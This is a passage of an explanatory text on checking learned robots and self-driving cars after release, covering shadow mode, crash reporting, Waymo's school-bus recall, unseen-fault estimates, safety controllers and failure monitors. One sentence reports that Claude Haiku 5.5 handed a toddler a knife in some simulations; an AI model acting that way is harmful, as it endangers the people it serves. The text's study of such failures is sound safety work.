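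The questions are useful because a repair may address only one of the answers. If engineers improve the obstacle detector but the company still counts only crashes, a later update could bring the halting back without anyone treating it as a fault.

### Can watching from outside show causes?

A self-driving car that stops beside a bush may have mistaken it for a person, received a faulty distance reading or followed a rule about narrow streets. All three would look the same on video. Sceptics therefore object that nobody can tell why a machine did something without access to its internals. Statistics may not help either. If cars stop more often in fog, the fog may be confusing their sensors, or it may be changing how people drive near them.

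Experiments can establish some causes of a robot's behaviour without access to its internals. If a researcher changes one condition at random and the behaviour changes with it, that condition made a difference, whatever happened inside the network. Xing and colleagues showed in this way that the camera's position was directing their robot arm. Access to the internals isn't enough on its own to establish a cause, since a feature inside a network can predict a movement without producing it.

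However, someone filming from the pavement usually can't vary the conditions at random. Video can show that a car has a habit and suggest when it occurs, but it is much weaker evidence of why. Even a good experiment shows only which outside condition matters, so engineers who want to repair the car still have to find out what that condition does inside it.

### Logs and interventions

Companies with test drivers can record every time a driver takes over. Automotive Fleet's *Google's Self-Driving Software Still Learning* (2016) reported that Google's cars in California had 272 detected technology failures in 14 months that required the driver to take control immediately. Most of the safety-related cases happened on city streets, not freeways, so the engineers knew where to look.

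California has required companies to report such disengagements every year, but the law firm Fenwick, in *Autonomous vehicle reporting data is driving AV innovation right off the road*, questions whether the figures are useful. One problem is that the number of interventions depends on the driver as well as the car. A nervous driver takes over sooner and more often than a relaxed one, so the same policy would look worse with the nervous driver.

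An intervention also prevents observers from seeing what the car would have done next. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that combines real and simulated driving and can continue the drive in simulation after a takeover. In one test, a car was turning left at a T-junction when the safety operator took over and let an oncoming vehicle pass. In the simulated continuation, the car completed the turn first, with gentler braking, and the oncoming vehicle slowed to let it through. *VP-AutoTest* classes the takeover as unnecessary, but that judgment depends on the simulated driver slowing down, which a real driver might not have done.

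### Letting a new policy watch

Engineers can also run a new policy on a car without letting it drive. This is shadow mode. A person or an older policy controls the car, while the new policy receives the same sensor readings and computes its own action. Software saves the moment for study if

‖π_new(o) − a‖ > d,

where a is the action the car really took and d is a threshold that the engineers choose.

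In a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla said it ran features in shadow mode on hundreds of thousands of customers' cars and compared them with both its Autopilot system and human drivers. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists shadow mode among several ways for a car to select recordings worth keeping. Another way is to train a detector on normal driving so that it flags anything that looks unusual.

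Shadow mode exposes a policy to rare situations before it can hurt anyone, but not to the situations its own mistakes would create. Suppose the policy would drift 2 centimetres to the left every second. Each comparison with the driver would show a tiny difference, probably below the threshold. If the policy were driving, a minute of uncorrected drift would put the car 1.2 metres to the left. Measuring errors on held-out demonstrations has the same weakness.

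Other road users also respond to the real driver's choices, not the policy's. The policy can differ from the driver without being wrong. *Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation* (2021) points out that a car can safely overtake at many moments, so there is no single correct path to compare with. Agreement doesn't prove the policy right either, because both the policy and the driver may have missed the same cyclist.

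### Releasing a version to part of the fleet

After shadow mode, a company can let the new version control a few machines and watch them before updating the rest. Suppose a fleet of cars makes 10,000 trips a day, 5 per cent of them with the new version, and engineers need three days to notice a fault and withdraw the update. If the new version fails once in 100 trips, it will fail about 15 times in those three days, compared with 300 if every car had received it.

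Staged release does much less to reveal rare faults. At 500 trips a day, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 trips will take about 200 days on average to appear. The company will probably have updated the whole fleet long before then.

If the company chooses at random which machines get new software first, a staged release is also an experiment, because the machines with and without it should differ only in their software. Companies don't always choose at random. By May 2023 Tesla had released its Full Self-Driving software to about 100,000 volunteers, according to the University of Copenhagen. Volunteers may drive on different roads from other owners, or pay closer attention, so where and how they drive, rather than the software, could explain a difference in crashes.

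Regulators can widen permissions in stages too. When Cruise began commercial driverless rides in San Francisco, regulators allowed them only from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., according to Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023). In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, exempted the robotaxi company Zoox from parts of eight vehicle standards. The exemption covers up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). NHTSA can update and expand what the cars may do as the technology matures, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). Such stages limit the harm a machine can do, but evidence from one stage may not apply to the next. For example, a car that has driven well only at night has not been tested in morning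 school traffic.

### Compulsory crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. The current version took effect on 16 June 2025, and in 2026 the agency asked to extend the reporting for three more years. The order separates automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving under set conditions, from Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person stays responsible. The order applies if either type of system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

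The table follows NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* and its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, air bag, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Vehicle towed away, none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
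| Lesser crash with property damage | Monthly report in most cases | No report |
| Obstruction without a crash | No report | No report |

The previous version required companies to report the most serious crashes within one day, and it covered every crash of an automated driving system, however small. NHTSA says that it often followed up only after several days anyway, and that companies usually contact it directly about the most notable crashes. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, criticised the cuts, especially the loss of tow-away reports for Level 2 cars.

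The last row matters for a habit like halting, because a car can block an ambulance without touching anything, and the order then requires no report. It also requires none when a car drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anything, a behavior that led to recalls at Waymo. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services, according to Mondaq. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reported that the head of the agency said companies must address the problem quickly.

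### What people on the pavement notice

For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) walked beside delivery robots in Seoul for a week in each of two districts. They chose places where the robots had worked for more than a year, so that the novelty would have worn off. The robots play a car horn or a polite recorded voice that says the words in the paper's title. People consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely moved aside. Near-collisions were frequent in the busier district, because many pedestrians were on their phones and didn't look down at a machine that barely reached their knees.

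Because the robot arrived and hit nobody, a company's log might record these trips as uneventful and leave out what the pedestrians did. Brown and colleagues describe another case, from Tallinn, where passers-by freed delivery robots stuck in the snow. A company that counted only completed deliveries would have missed this help and given its robots all the credit.

Brown and colleagues' study used six hours of video of cleaning robots at a large European airport. The robots were technically proficient but did not recognise which people were together or what different parts of the building were for. A robot's sudden stop could make a traveller stop too, leaving each waiting for the other. The researchers examined short sequences closely and did not set out to measure how often this happened. Their method helps engineers recognise a kind of behaviour that had not been named in any earlier test.

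Outsiders also notice problems that machines cause for people who never chose to use them. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), based on interviews with robot builders and people with mobility disabilities, reports that delivery robots may obstruct the pavements that disabled people need.

### What distorts the record

Crash counts are hard to compare between companies because NHTSA does not require them to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. For example, a company with 40 crashes over 20 million miles has 2 crashes per million miles, while a company with 10 crashes over 2 million miles has 5. Without the mileage, the first company would look worse.

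Under-reporting can also reverse a comparison. A car with good data links may send its maker a crash report almost immediately, while the maker of a simpler Level 2 car may learn of a crash only if the owner reports it. If two makers each have 100 reportable crashes, but one learns of 95 and the other of 30, the maker with better records appears about three times as dangerous.

Automatic logs have a different gap, because they can miss failures that the technology doesn't detect. Google's count of 272 failures included only detected ones. A policy that does the wrong thing may not set off an alarm, and engineers tend to write triggers for faults they already expect. Saving recordings of randomly chosen ordinary trips for people to watch would help find the failures that the logs miss.

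Video from the public has no such triggers, but people mostly upload what is funny or alarming, so the number of clips is a poor measure of how often something happens. Some clips are also fake. *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (2025), which drew on 60 YouTube videos and 29 Reddit discussions, left out TikTok partly because AI-generated videos, such as cats driving cars, dominated the search results.

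Companies control much of the best evidence. Brown told the University of Copenhagen that the cars' road performance is a well-kept trade secret, which is why his team turned to YouTube. Even in NHTSA's public crash data, companies can ask the agency to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. Without the software version, outsiders cannot connect a behaviour to the update that introduced it.

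Updates during a study also make its results harder to interpret. If a car halts needlessly 10 times per 1,000 trips for six months, then twice per 1,000 for the six months after an update, the year's average of 6 describes neither version. A change in the reporting rules can have a similar effect. The thresholds introduced in June 2025 would reduce the number of reported crashes even if the cars drove exactly as before.

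### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

In *Expect the Unexpected*, Honig and Oron-Gilad (2021) argue that better design will never fully eliminate unexpected failures, because the places where robots work and the people around them change. Engineers can still estimate how much remains unseen by using a method that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised. Biologists use it to estimate how many animals belong to species they have not yet found.

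Suppose that a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events, which people have sorted into kinds, and that 40 kinds have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of an unseen kind is

(kinds seen once) / (all events) = 40 / 10,000 = 0.4%.

The reason is that 40 of the 10,000 events in the log are the only ones of their kind, so an event picked at random has a 40 in 10,000 chance of looking new to someone who has read only the other 9,999. If pₖ is the probability that an event is of kind k, then after N events the expected chance that the next is of a new kind is the sum of pₖ(1 − pₖ)ᴺ over all kinds. The expected number of kinds seen once, divided by N, is the sum of pₖ(1 − pₖ)ᴺ⁻¹, which is almost the same.

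By this estimate, about four of the next 1,000 events should be of kinds that nobody has logged. The method doesn't predict what they will be or how much harm they will do. The estimate also depends on how people sort the log. If they group all needless stops together, fewer kinds will have occurred only once than if they sort the stops by cause.

The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same and that one event does not make another more likely. A new city, the first snow or an update to the weights breaks the first assumption, so a low estimate for last month's policy may not hold for this month's. The estimate also leaves out any event that the triggers failed to log.

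### Who agreed to the test?

All of this requires machines in public places, where the people around them have rarely agreed to take part. A veteran engineer raised a version of this objection in SAE International's *End Public 'Shadow' Driving!* (2019). He opposed test driving in which a person at the wheel hands control to the system, which is different from shadow mode. He disputed that this person can react fast enough to prevent harm, and argued for developing the cars through simulation and systems engineering instead.

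Defenders can reply that simulation can't supply events its designers never imagined, and that human drivers kill people too, so delaying a safer machine allows avoidable deaths. Both points are right, but the second assumes that the machine is safer, which is often what observers are trying to find out. The need for data is a good reason to watch a machine already shown to be safe enough for the street, but not to put a doubtful one there to learn from it.

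Companies can reduce the exposure by using shadow mode first, then a small release that ends if failures reach a limit set in advance. Neither step gives bystanders a choice. A Tesla volunteer can switch the software off, but the family at the kerb could only jump back. The objection is strongest where a company keeps the results private, because the public then shares the risk of the test without being able to check them.

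## What did field observation find when Waymo's cars passed school buses?

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis were passing stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. A television station, a school district's cameras and Waymo's own monitoring all detected the fault. All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus while children get on or off. Waymo repaired its software that November, but a year later regulators were asking whether the repair had worked.

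### How people noticed

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of an Atlanta side street next to a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm.

NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the local station WXIA-TV broadcast a video that month of a Waymo going around a school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, citing media reports. The agency's crash-reporting order did not cover the incident because there had been no crash. The agency knew of only one case, but it judged that earlier ones were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

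The news prompted the Austin Independent School District to search its video. The district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. An assistant police chief says in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the district's bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo. By 20 November, the district had counted 19 violations since the school year began in August. Atlanta's schools had recorded six since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

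Austin had bought the cameras to catch human drivers, but they film any vehicle that passes a bus illegally, so they could record this fault even though nobody had expected it from a robotaxi.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus on 22 September and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found this event through field monitoring and calls it the first known case of the fault. The date matches the Atlanta incident, but that car stopped before going on, so the two may be different events. Waymo does not give the date it found the case, so it is unclear whether the company or the television station noticed the problem first.

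### A car that tried not to get in the way

Waymo traced the fault to a feature designed to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature had not caused this problem before. A software release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do, and Waymo installed it widely in mid-September. After that, the software in a car waiting for a stopped school bus sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

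The old feature and the new predictions each make sense separately, since a car shouldn't block a bus that is trying to leave, and better predictions should make driving safer. The fault appeared when the car used the two together, so engineers who tested only the accuracy of the new predictions could easily have missed it.

With Waymo's corrective software update, a car should now stay still for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm, even if the software calculates that the car is in the way. Waymo did not describe the update's other improvements around school buses.

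Waymo did not say in its recall report whether the changed method was learned, or which other parts of the driving system are. The method may have been learned, since neural networks are often used to predict what other road users will do, and Waymo's researchers have published several that do this. But neither Waymo, in its report, nor NHTSA, in its published filings, attributed the fault to a learned component. The case shows how people find a fault in a large driving system and check a repair, but it is not evidence that learning caused the fault.

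The explanation may also cover only some of the incidents. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November. Austin's violations began in the first week of classes in August, before Waymo had widely installed the new release, and some of Atlanta's may date from the spring. Waymo gave a different explanation for the Atlanta incident that started the investigation, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The company said the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and the lights and stop sign were not visible.

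### How the repair reached the cars

Waymo owns the cars, so it can update them without asking anyone to take them to a garage. It usually releases new software on a regular schedule, but on 30 October 2025 its Field Safety Committee decided not to wait for the next release. Waymo validated the fix, then installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November. This process resembles retraining in rounds more than continuous updating.

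Every affected car already had the new software when Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December. The company filed the recall, for 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. No car had to go in for the fix, and the recall mainly put the fault and its repair on the public record.

Waymo installed the new software gradually, which made the first evidence about the repair hard to interpret. On 5 November, Waymo wrote to Austin's school district, Austin ISD, that updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five violations had happened since that letter and that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". But NewsNation reported that the most recent violation was on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the software, so some of the cars involved may still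 have been running the old version.

The district also demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee the cars would obey the law. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in an email on 24 November whether it would comply (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined to keep its cars off the road during those hours.

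An incident on 1 December was stronger evidence that the repair had not worked. A Waymo drove past a school bus while students were boarding, after the bus had stood with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. Waymo said every car had received the update two weeks earlier. That month, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area", as quoted in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025).

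In early December, Austin's school district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Peña later said the company was working with the district to collect data on different lighting patterns and conditions, according to The Verge Today (2026). He did not specify whether Waymo would use the data to train a neural network, to test its existing software or both. The district's head of transport told School Transportation News that there were two or three more violations after the tests. By mid-January 2026, Austin had counted 24 violations.

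### A wrong answer from Michigan

In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also began investigating. The NTSB is a federal agency that looks for the causes of accidents and recommends changes, but does not regulate. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January.

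An empty Waymo approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, and then the worker answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

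In this incident, the car stopped correctly, then drove on too early after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. On video, this would look much like the fault in the recall, in which a car also stops and then drives on too early. But changing how the software ranks its priorities might not have prevented this incident. Waymo might instead have to improve what remote workers see, reword the question, or stop the car from acting on the answer while its own cameras show flashing lights.

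The NTSB has not yet determined why the worker answered "No" or the probable cause of this and the other Austin incidents. A detailed report was expected to take one to two years, according to School Bus Fleet.

### Most of the incidents came after the repair

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the problem. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo gave for finishing the repair. It will assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

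This does not yet prove that the repair failed. Suppose that Waymo's cars met 10,000 stopped school buses before the repair and passed 20 of them illegally. Over the following year, a larger fleet met 50,000 and illegally passed 25. Most of the 45 violations would have come after the repair, even though the rate fell from 20 to 5 per 10,000 encounters. More people were also looking for violations once the story was in the news, which would raise the later count.

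NHTSA has kept its total count confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing. But Austin's school district counted 19 violations in the 13 weeks before the repair was complete, or about 1.5 a week, and five more in the next eight weeks. If about three of those eight weeks were school holidays, the later rate was roughly one per school week. Even if the true rate had not changed, a count of five or fewer would appear about a quarter of the time, so these numbers are too small to show whether the November repair helped.

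Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If this is true and Austin's cameras are still catching violations as before, it is much better evidence of improvement. At one violation per school week, the cameras would have recorded about 20 in 20 weeks. But the improvement might come from later changes, since Peña said Waymo was still developing fixes in early 2026. A car can also pass a bus without receiving a citation.

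In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version was running in each incident. It also asked for video showing the path the car had planned and the movements it had predicted for other road users. With this information, investigators could compare violations per encounter across software versions and distinguish bad predictions by the software from bad answers by remote workers.

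The filings give different numbers of cars. NHTSA estimated 2,000 when it opened its first investigation. Two months later, Waymo's recall report gave the company's own count of 3,067, which should replace that estimate. The recall query covers 2,895 cars, and it is unclear why this is 172 fewer than in the recall report. Waymo may have retired some cars or corrected its count, but RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) says Waymo had finished updating 2,895 cars in November 2025, while the recall report says all 3,067 had received the update by then.

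### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

Waymo handled two later faults by limiting where its cars could drive while it worked on a repair.

| Fault | Recall reported | Cars | Waymo's first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | New software |
| Entering flooded roads | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| Entering closed freeway construction zones | 12 June 2026 | 3,871 | Limits on freeway driving |

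On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, but slowed down and kept going. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company changed its weather controls and maps that same day to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. The construction-zone recall followed in June. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) records that Waymo restricted freeway driving and promised software to detect and avoid such zones.

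In November 2026, after more trouble with closed lanes, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said three of the cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a Highway Patrol car that was controlling traffic. Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. According to the Machine Record, a register of robot incidents that relies on press reports for this account, Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault and was still developing a remedy.

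It is unclear when the Burlingame incidents happened and whether those cars had the software that Waymo promised in June. If they had it, the repair was inadequate. If they were driving on freeways after June without it, the restrictions were too narrow or ended too soon.

### How a safe average can hide a dangerous fault

When Waymo recalled its software over the school buses in December 2025, it was also claiming 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operated, and 92 per cent fewer with injured pedestrians. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* also gives a figure of 80 per cent fewer injury crashes overall. NPR notes that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. But Ars Technica has republished articles from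 that newsletter, so the two analyses may not be independent.

The results depend on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Police records miss many minor crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. But Waymo chooses where its cars operate, and its cities may be easier to drive in than the places an average driver goes. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, which is enough to compare injuries but well short of the 275 million miles without a death that RAND calculated are needed.

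Even if Waymo's figures are right, its cars could still be dangerous near school buses. A car's overall crash rate is

R = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + …,

where each s is the share of its miles driven in one kind of situation and each r is the crash rate in that situation. Suppose that people have one injury crash per million miles everywhere. A robotaxi has 0.2 on ordinary roads but 10 near stopped school buses, where it drives one mile in 10,000. Its overall rate is

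0.9999 × 0.2 + 0.0001 × 10 ≈ 0.201.

A self-driving car could have 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall and still be ten times as dangerous as they are near school buses. Engineers who looked only at the overall crash rate would hardly notice the added danger near school buses.

None of the school bus incidents Waymo reported led to a collision, so they did not affect its crash rate. The company argues that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. But Austin and Atlanta had recorded only about 30 such passes by mid-January 2026. By the rule of three, 30 passes without a collision show only that fewer than about 10 per cent would end in one. The true risk is probably far lower, judging by human drivers. They pass Austin's buses illegally about 7,000 times a year, while NHTSA attributed 61 deaths nationwide to illegal passing between 2000 and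 2023, according to The Verge Today.

Whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers around school buses depends on whether illegal passes are counted per vehicle or per encounter with a bus. An opinion piece in School Transportation News, *intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses*, calculates that one in four Waymo cars in Austin had passed a bus illegally, compared with one in 263 ordinary vehicles, which makes Waymo's rate per vehicle about 65 times as high. But a robotaxi may spend most of the day on the road, while many private cars rarely meet a school bus. If each Waymo met ten times as many buses as an ordinary vehicle, it would be about 6.5 times as likely to pass illegally at each encounter. Waymo would also need a count of encounters to support its claim to be better than human drivers, and its recall report doesn't give one.

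According to the same article, only 1 per cent of human drivers repeat the offence, whereas Waymo's cars repeated it 24 times in seven months. A fine can teach a human driver to stop for buses, but Waymo's cars run shared software, so when one car is cited, the others may keep making the same mistake until engineers change that software.

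## What can be guaranteed about a machine that keeps learning?

Waymo's engineers could fix the school bus fault only after somebody had noticed it. To protect people from faults that nobody has noticed yet, engineers set limits outside the policy, such as a top speed for the arm, that apply no matter what the policy has learned.

### Freezing the weights between releases

The simplest measure is to keep the weights fixed while the robots work and change them only in numbered releases, as engineers do when they retrain in rounds. Engineers can confirm that a robot is running the version they tested by computing a hash of its weights, a short code that almost certainly changes if even one weight does.

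Freezing the robot's policy guarantees that the engineers' test results still describe it, though only in conditions like those of the tests. If the robot also consults a stored history of its attempts, engineers have to freeze or clear that history too.

The drawback is that robots repeat known mistakes until the next release. If a fault makes each of 1,000 robots spoil two shirts a day, the fleet could spoil 60,000 shirts between monthly releases. Updating the robots continuously could end the fault within hours, but they would then run many versions that nobody had tested.

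### A simple controller that can overrule the network

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a way to use complicated software safely in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). In his Simplex architecture, a complicated controller normally runs the machine, and a simple one that engineers have verified can take over. A checker switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state where that controller could no longer keep it safe.

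For the shirt-folding robot, the learned policy would be the complicated controller, and the simple one might only apply the brakes. Suppose that the arm must never hit a person while it is moving. The checker then needs to know how much room the arm requires to stop:

S = m + vt + v²/(2b) + u(t + v/b).

Here v is the arm's top speed, t is the delay before the brakes act (including the time until the next check), b is the braking deceleration, u is the highest speed at which a person might approach, and m is a margin for measurement errors. The terms vt and v²/(2b) are the distances the arm travels before and during braking. The last term is the distance the person covers in that time.

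If the arm moves at up to 1 metre per second, the delay is 0.1 seconds, the brakes slow the arm by 5 metres per second every second, the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the margin is 0.1 metres, then

S = 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.78 metres.

As long as everyone is more than 78 centimetres away, the checker lets the policy's commands through. Otherwise it applies the brakes, and the arm stops before anyone reaches it. This argument does not depend on the policy's weights, so it remains valid after every update, as long as learning cannot alter the checker, the brakes or the speed limit.

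The argument holds only if the sensors detect the person and the person doesn't move too fast. A child who runs in at 3 metres per second covers 0.9 metres in the 0.3 seconds the arm needs to stop, so the arm could still hit the child. Stopping also has to be safe, and often it isn't. A two-legged robot may fall over if its motors stop, and a car that halts in its lane may block an ambulance. Engineers then need a backup that can balance or pull over, which is much harder to verify than a brake.

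In a narrow laundry, this robot would stop every time someone walked past. Limiting its speed to 0.25 metres per second would reduce the distance it needs to 37 centimetres, but it would fold more slowly.

Limits on movement also don't prevent harms that depend little on how the robot moves. A robot that hands things to people has to come within their reach, so its engineers limit its speed and force instead of its distance from them. It could stay within those limits and still give a patient the wrong medicine, or give a toddler a knife, as Claude Haiku 5.5 did in some simulations. To prevent this, the checker would have to recognise knives and toddlers. That would probably take another learned network, which engineers could not verify the way they can verify a brake.

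### Alarms for failures in progress

A run-time monitor is meant to detect that a task is going wrong while the robot is still doing it. At each moment, it computes a score for how much the run so far differs from successful ones and raises an alarm the first time the score passes a threshold. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines the false-alarm rate as the share of successful runs in which the alarm goes off at any point. Lowering the threshold catches more failures and catches them sooner, but it also interrupts more successful runs.

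Recent monitors catch most failures in tests. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor with two parts. One checks whether the policy's plans are consistent from one moment to the next, and it caught 99 per cent of erratic failures. The other uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the task is progressing. Together they caught every failure, with false alarms in 13 per cent of successful runs. MIND, the monitor from Ahmed and colleagues, did almost as well in simulation, with only 3 per cent false alarms.

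Even a 3 per cent false-alarm rate is high when failures are rare. If a robot folds 500 shirts a day and fails on 2 per cent of them, a monitor with MIND's simulated rates would raise about 10 correct alarms and 15 false ones. As the policy improves, a larger share of the alarms will be false, and staff may start to ignore them.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated when an alarm is worth acting on. They ran two VLAs on simulated table-top tasks and assumed that after an alarm the robot stops, resets and starts again. They measured all costs in resets and set the cost of a typical successful run at 0.1. For one policy and monitor, their figures work out as follows over 1,000 attempts:

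- About 137 attempts fail, and the monitor catches 121 of them.
- Each catch ends a doomed attempt 87 steps early, which is worth about 0.09 resets. Together the catches save about 10.8 resets.
- Each false alarm costs about 1.24 resets, because the robot has to reset and repeat a task that it would have finished.
- The monitor can therefore afford about 8.7 false alarms among the 863 successful attempts, or 1 per cent.

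The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25 per cent, so ignoring it would have been better. Even a monitor that caught every failure at the first moment would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate was no higher than 2.0 to 3.3 per cent. The thresholds also worked poorly on new runs. The target was 5 per cent false alarms, but another type of monitor averaged 26.5 per cent.

Alarms may still be useful for dangerous robots. Every failure in the simulations was a robot running out of time, so the calculation includes no breakages or injuries. If each caught failure also avoided damage equivalent to one reset, the acceptable rate would rise to about 11 per cent, and this monitor would be worth using.

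An alarm must also come while the failure can still be prevented. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted one policy from saved moments in each of its 66 failed attempts. They found a moment from which simply continuing gave it at least a roughly even chance of success in only 14 of them. A scripted recovery, in which the arm backed away before trying again, raised the number to 34. But with a deliberately weakened version of the same policy, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures. Alarms often came after the last recoverable moment.

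A monitor gives no guarantee about any particular run, and it can miss every failure of a certain kind. When a real robot arm had to stack two cups inside a third, the best version of MIND caught every attempt that failed on the second cup and none that failed on the first. A robot that smoothly hands someone the wrong bottle may not trigger an alarm, because the run may look like a successful one.

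### Regression tests and rollback

Before releasing a new version, engineers can repeat the tests that the old version passed. These regression tests limit how much worse the robot can have become at the tasks they cover. If a robot has 200 skills and engineers test each one 50 times, at five minutes a run, the testing takes about 35 days of robot time. If they flag any drop in score large enough that an unchanged skill would show it only 1 time in 20, they will also flag about ten skills that haven't changed.

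The tests cannot protect skills that nobody included, such as pushing in the case of Garg and colleagues' robot.

If a fault gets through, engineers can roll back by reinstalling the previous checkpoint. The robot then behaves as the old version did, including its old faults. Rollback requires a saved copy that still works with the current hardware and software, and someone has to notice the problem. A small first release limits the harm until then. Rollback does not change the training recordings, so if bad examples caused the fault, the next round of training may bring it back.

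Engineers may not know how far back to go when they restore an earlier version. A fleet that learns continuously might have saved 1,000 versions since the last one they trusted. If the fault appeared once and stayed, they could find the first bad version in about ten tests by testing the middle version, ruling out half the range, and repeating. But if the fault comes and goes from one saved version to the next, as poor walking did in Block and colleagues' simulations, this search could identify the wrong version.

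### RoboSAPIENS: checking a change before the robot makes it

Freezing and rollback keep a robot at a version that people have already tested. Researchers in a more ambitious EU-funded project, RoboSAPIENS, want robots to adapt to drastic, unexpected changes while staying at least as safe as before, according to *Robotic Safe Adaptation In unprecedented Situations*, the project's report on CORDIS, the EU's research website. The project began in January 2024 and has ten partners in eight countries, according to NTNU's *RoboSAPIENS*.

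Suppose that a robot is taking a laptop apart and meets a screw that won't turn. Under the project's scheme, its software would go through these steps:

1. Monitor: it notices that the screw hasn't moved.
2. Analyse: it compares the sensor readings with past cases to find a likely cause.
3. Plan: it proposes a change, such as a different tool or more force.
4. Legitimate: it checks by simulation and other methods whether the change would meet the safety requirements.
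5. Execute: the robot carries out the plan if it passed.

Engineers already used a loop with the other four steps and a shared store of knowledge. RoboSAPIENS adds the "legitimate" step and a separate checker beside the robot's controller that monitors whether the assumptions behind the approval still hold.

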